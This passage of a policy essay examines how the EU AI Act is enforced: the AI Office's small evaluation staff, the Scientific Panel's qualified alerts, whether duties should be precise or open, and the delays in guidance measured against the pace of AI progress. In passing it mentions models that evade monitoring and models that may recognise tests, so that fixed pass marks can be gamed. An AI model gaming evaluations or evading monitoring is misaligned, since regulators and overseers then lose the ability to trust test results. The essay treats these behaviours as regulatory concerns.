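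The AI Office has limited staff for checking. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office has help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which by September was testing frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, who may know about a failed test that was left out of the report.

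### What the Scientific Panel can add

The Scientific Panel of independent experts is another check. Its members can't work for a provider or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert can lead the Commission to bring a model under Article 55 even if its provider never declared it.

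The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Any members can start preparing an alert, but at least a simple majority of the Panel must approve it, which is 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but that wording is from the preamble, and the article provides only that the Commission "may" act.

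The Panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence. A third of the Panel's members must authorise any request for documents from a provider, and the AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office then shows the documents only to the members working on that task. It pays members only for tasks it has requested, so they are unpaid when they prepare an alert on their own initiative. The AI Office and the Commission's research department provide the Panel's secretariat, which must publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material. The regulation does not expressly require it to publish alerts.

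The Commission does not appear to have announced an alert so far, but members of the scientific panel have helped less formally. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and monitoring, they contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Experts who know how models evade monitoring can ask about details that a company's summary might leave out.

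An alert could do more when the AI Office hesitates, for example because a recall would anger a foreign government. The AI Office would have to decide within two weeks, with 31 experts on record that the risk is serious. That pressure would be effective only if the Commission published the alert, or at least its reasons for closing one. The Panel can't solve the measurement problem either. Its members can judge whether a company used the best available test, but they have no better test of their own and no mandate to set the acceptable level of risk.

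### The case for vaguer duties

If guidance can't define "safe enough", legislators might do better to leave the duty broad and let regulators judge each case. Under precise rules, a developer can stop adding precautions once it complies. A company that knows exactly which tests the AI Office requires can train its model to pass them, and a list of tests written in 2025 would miss much of what models could do in 2026. Under an open duty such as "state of the art", the requirement rises as the science advances, and the company has to explain why its precautions are sufficient.

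Vague duties also suit frontier developers better than most companies. A small maker of recruitment software can't afford to go to court over the meaning of one word, but OpenAI and Google have lawyers, safety researchers and direct access to the regulator. These companies also know more about their models than any official does, so it makes sense to expect them to do the explaining.

The argument depends on a regulator that can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The AI Office has a few dozen evaluators and relies mostly on the companies' own data, so it may not always be able to. If nobody can check compliance with a vague duty, each company sets its own standard. Competition makes this worse, because a cautious developer that delays a model can't be sure its rivals read the duty as strictly.

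Fines are also harder to defend when a duty is vague. Under EU law, a company must be able to foresee that its conduct could lead to a penalty. The CJEU has accepted broad terms in competition law, partly because large companies can take legal advice and past decisions show how authorities apply those terms. There are no such decisions on Article 55 yet. A provider fined for an inadequate evaluation could plausibly argue that nobody had told it what an adequate one was, and the Commission's best response would be to point to the Code and the guidelines.

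Guidance should probably be precise where facts are easy to check and open where the science is unsettled. A five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack leaves companies nearly as much flexibility, and officials can see whether a company met it. The same is true of requirements to name a risk officer or let in outside evaluators. A fixed pass mark on a particular test would be a mistake while models may recognise the test, because a company could meet it and then cite the result as a defence. An open duty is safer for questions the science has not settled, provided that the AI Office can run its own tests and is willing to reject a company's reasoning.

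## Can guidance keep pace with AI?

Precise guidance helps a company only if it arrives before the company has to comply. The AI Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026, six months before the high-risk duties were to begin. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released a draft on 19 May, 75 days before the duties were to begin. The Commission then extended its consultation to 23 July, which would have left the maker of the CV software ten days to prepare under the original timetable. The amendment that postponed those duties took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

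### How long guidance takes

| Document | Starting point | When it came | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on banned AI practices | Bans applied on 2 February 2025 | 4 February 2025 | 2 days after the bans |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Due 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 69 days late |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | Due 2 August 2025 | Draft on 26 September 2025 | 55 days late, as a draft |
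| High-risk guidelines | Due 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | 106 days late, as a draft |
| Transparency guidelines | Duties applied on 2 August 2026 | July 2026 | Just before the duties |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | Due April 2025 | First one in October 2026 | About 18 months late |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 on AI models | Question asked on 4 September 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 104 days |
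| EDPB guidelines on the right of access | Draft of 18 January 2022 | Final text on 28 March 2023 | 434 days |

Of the Commission's guidance in 2026, the transparency guidelines came closest to being on time. NewsNow's *AI Act News* listed a law firm's briefing on the final version by 31 July, and the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the transparency duties on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A company could hardly redesign a product in that time. Legislators eased the problem by giving providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to mark AI-generated content.

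The EDPB answered the Irish authority's questions about AI models faster because Article 64(3) of the GDPR gave it at most fourteen weeks. It took 104 days, slightly over that limit, because the period starts only when the file is complete.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has no deadline for finishing its ordinary guidelines. It took fourteen months to finalise its draft guidelines on the right of access, which lets people ask a company for a copy of their data, even though that right is one of the oldest parts of data protection law. It can move faster under pressure, and finalised its recommendations on data transfers in about seven months while thousands of companies were waiting to learn whether they could keep using American suppliers.

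### How far AI moves in the meantime

In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated how quickly models are taking on longer tasks. They measured this by the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and which is the time skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

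Over a delay of T months, the time horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6):

- 3.5 months, the delay of the high-risk draft: about 2
- 12 months: about 10
- 14.3 months, the time the EDPB took to finalise its right of access guidelines: about 16
- 16 months, the postponement of the duties for recruitment software: about 22

If the trend continues, officials who need another year to finish a guideline will publish it when models can handle tasks of around 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks.

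The rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error either way would put a year's growth between eight and thirteen times. The horizons are much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

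A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than getting from thirty minutes to five hours. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so recent doublings are probably more comparable with one another than early ones.

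Ordinary work also changes more slowly than test results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Models are weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The tenfold figure is therefore a better guide for officials who worry about hacking, where success is easy to check, than for those who regulate recruitment.

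Some legal concepts still apply as models become more capable. How long a task software can complete does not affect whether it evaluates job applicants by ranking them, or who counts as its provider. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems also applies a general principle to AI agents. According to William Fry, it treats agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose as one system, just as it treats a product that a company has split into modules. If the CV software became an agent that searched for candidates, wrote to them and booked interviews, this part of the draft would still apply.

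Guidance ages much faster when it depends on what models can do. A training computation threshold, an example of a "dangerous" capability, or a list of tests can be out of date within months.

### The 2014 opinion on anonymisation

Delay would matter less if guidance stated principles that lasted for decades. The Article 29 Working Party came close with its Opinion 05/2014 on anonymisation techniques, adopted in April 2014. It proposed judging whether a dataset is anonymous by asking whether anyone can single out a person in it, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person from it.

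These questions still work. If the maker of the CV software deletes the names from its 200,000 old applications, someone who knows the region might still single out the only applicant with a theology degree and a forklift licence. In December 2024, more than ten years after the Working Party wrote its opinion, the EDPB told authorities to consider the same three questions when they assess whether an AI model is anonymous.

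The Working Party had written about datasets, not trained models, so the EDPB had to add a separate test for models. Between 2014 and 2024, developers had no common European answer on whether the GDPR applied to a finished model.

Another part of the opinion held up less well in court. The Working Party wrote that detailed records about individuals stay personal data for everyone who receives them, as long as the original holder keeps the raw data. In a 2016 case about internet addresses, the CJEU instead asked what means of identification a website operator was reasonably likely to use. In the 2025 SRB case, it refused to treat coded data as personal for every recipient. For years, the official advice to companies that received coded records was stricter than the court's eventual reading of the law.

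The opinion's status was also unclear. When the EDPB began work in 2018, it endorsed sixteen of the Working Party's documents on the GDPR. The anonymisation opinion, which predated the GDPR, was not among them, but nobody withdrew it. The EDPB planned a replacement in its work programme for 2021 and 2022, but in December 2024 the 2014 text was still the latest it could refer authorities to.

Nobody appears to have measured how this affected companies. A cautious company would have treated coded data as personal and either paid for the paperwork or dropped the project, while a less cautious one could have cited the court and gone ahead. The opinion is good evidence that a well-chosen test can outlast the technology it was written for, but it also shows that someone has to revise the text when the case law or the technology changes. The EDPB did that for AI models only when the Irish authority's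 questions triggered a fourteen-week deadline.

### Why drafting is slow

Consultation takes up much of the time needed to produce guidance. The Commission's consultation on high-risk systems ran for 65 days, and officials then had to read the replies. They had already missed the February deadline because they wanted to consider earlier feedback, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Skipping consultation would save months but lose useful corrections, such as the tenfold increase in the computation threshold for general-purpose models that followed consultation.

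Reaching agreement also takes time. The EDPB needs a majority of authorities from 30 countries and usually aims for a larger one, and the Commission has to involve the AI Board. Officials who disagree can keep negotiating or choose wording vague enough for everyone to accept, so rushed guidance tends to be vaguer.

Translation can also delay guidance, since the EU has 24 official languages. The Commission published its guidelines on banned practices on 4 February 2025 but did not formally adopt them until 29 July, and translation probably accounts for part of that gap. Companies could read the text in the meantime, although its legal status was uncertain.

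Both the EDPB and the AI Office are short of staff. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, EU legislators asked for enough permanent experts at the AI Office but left the funding to the budget procedure.

The law also changed while officials were interpreting it. The Commission drafted its explanation of "safety component" while legislators were rewriting the definition. If legislators had chosen a different definition, part of the draft would have been wasted.

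### Late guidance as a reason to postpone the law

The first delays were in the standards, which the Commission requested from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a revised one in August 2025. The only standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, so it doesn't set a limit on bias for the maker of the CV software. The Commission had not yet requested any standards on general-purpose models.

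In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Its guidelines were not due until February 2026, so their lateness cannot have been the original reason, but it strengthened the case for postponement. Duball writes that it "played a key role" in how quickly legislators passed the amendment. More than 110 companies in the EU had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because they lacked guidance and standards. In January 2026 Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told members of the European Parliament that the amendment would give "a bit more time" to work on guidelines, specifications or standards.

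Legislators gave the same reason, citing the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the late appointment of national authorities. They concluded that keeping the old date would raise costs too much. Publishing the guidelines on time would not have solved all of this, because several countries still had no enforcement body. William Fry considers the Commission's reasons defensible but warns that the duties have barely changed and that companies that wait until 2027 to prepare will run out of time.

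The Commission wanted the duties to start a fixed number of months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or by a cut-off date at the latest. Legislators set fixed dates instead. That was the better choice, because the Commission was responsible for much of the delay and, under its plan, would also have decided when the duties began.

The sixteen-month postponement can leave people affected by AI systems without protection for longer than sixteen months. A single lawful sale before the deadline exempts every later copy of a system from the high-risk duties, as long as its design stays much the same. If the maker of the CV software sells its first licence in November 2027, job applicants may go without the protection of Article 9 for years.

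Delay also creates a poor incentive, because companies that want the duties to start later benefit when standards are late, and many of the experts who write standards work for such companies. There is no evidence that they slowed the work deliberately. But after one postponement, anyone who wants another will have a ready argument if the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027.

### Deadlines that somebody enforces

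The simplest remedy for late guidance is a deadline. Legislators have added several for the Commission:

- 1 August 2027: guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law
- 2 August 2027: binding rules on which of the Act's duties may be limited for regulated products
- 2 September 2027: guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale

Legislators also did not postpone the Commission's duty to publish the high-risk classification guidelines, so the February 2026 deadline still stands, though the Commission missed it long ago. The maker of the CV software most needs the guidelines on how to apply Article 9 and the other requirements, but those have no deadline. Legislators wrote only that supporting measures should be in place "in due time".

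A missed deadline rarely has consequences. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states and EU institutions sue the Commission for failing to act, but a company can't use it to demand a recommendation or an opinion. Sweden won such a case in December 2015, after the Commission missed a 2013 deadline for setting criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission adopted the first of those criteria only in September 2017.

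The EDPB's deadline works better partly because it applies to a narrow question from one authority. The AI Board could answer narrow questions in the same way, such as whether a CV search engine that sorts by relevance is high-risk. It would need a time limit and enough staff to draft the answers, and it might miss problems without a consultation.

### Binding rules that are quicker than legislation

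If the standards bodies fail to deliver on time, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply, just as if it had followed a standard, and one that doesn't must justify its own solution as equally good. This would help the maker of the CV software more than another guideline would. But the Commission would need the expertise that it asked the standards bodies to supply, and it would have to choose between competing values, which the standards bodies may also have struggled to do.

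The Commission can also adopt delegated acts, which can amend parts of the AI Act without a full legislative procedure. It may use them to change the list of high-risk uses, the exemptions and the computation threshold for systemic risk. After it adopts an act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object and may extend that period by another three. At METR's rate, the time horizon would grow about threefold in those six months, not counting the time spent drafting the act. A delegated act is still faster than the full legislative procedure and, unlike a guideline, it is binding. But legislators did not give the Commission the power to define acceptable risk for recruitment software through a delegated act.

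### Living documents and informal answers

Officials can also publish early and revise often. The Commission did some of this with its high-risk draft, writing that its examples "may be updated over time". New examples would suit fast-moving subjects such as AI agents, and the Commission could add them without reopening the whole text.

Frequent changes to guidance create problems for companies that have acted on an earlier version. If the Commission treated relevance-sorted CV search as exempt in March and as high-risk in June, a company that had built its product in April would find it treated as high-risk despite having followed official advice. Numbered versions, a public record of changes and a notice period before a stricter reading applies would reduce that risk. The Commission would also have to decide which changes need consultation. If all of them did, a living document would be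 hardly faster to update than an ordinary one.

Informal answers are quicker still. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk takes questions from companies, but its answers don't bind the authorities that enforce the Act. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, publish "no-action letters" telling a company that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts it has described. Other companies can compare their own situations with those in the letters. National AI authorities could publish similar letters, but unless they coordinated, the maker of the CV software might get a reassuring letter in one country and a refusal in another.

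### Yearly reviews

SB 53, the frontier AI law that California adopted in September 2025, defines a frontier model mainly by whether its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess technical developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

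The review is regular and covers the kind of rule that goes out of date fastest. But the department can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold remains in force until the legislature acts. The review also covers only who falls under the law, not whether developers' safety tests are still good enough.

The EU has a similar procedure. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission reviews the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices once a year. It can change the high-risk list by delegated act, but adding a ban takes new legislation, as it did for systems that generate intimate images without consent. Neither review covers guidelines, but the Commission could commit to checking them every year as well, starting with the ones that depend on computation thresholds or on what current models can do.
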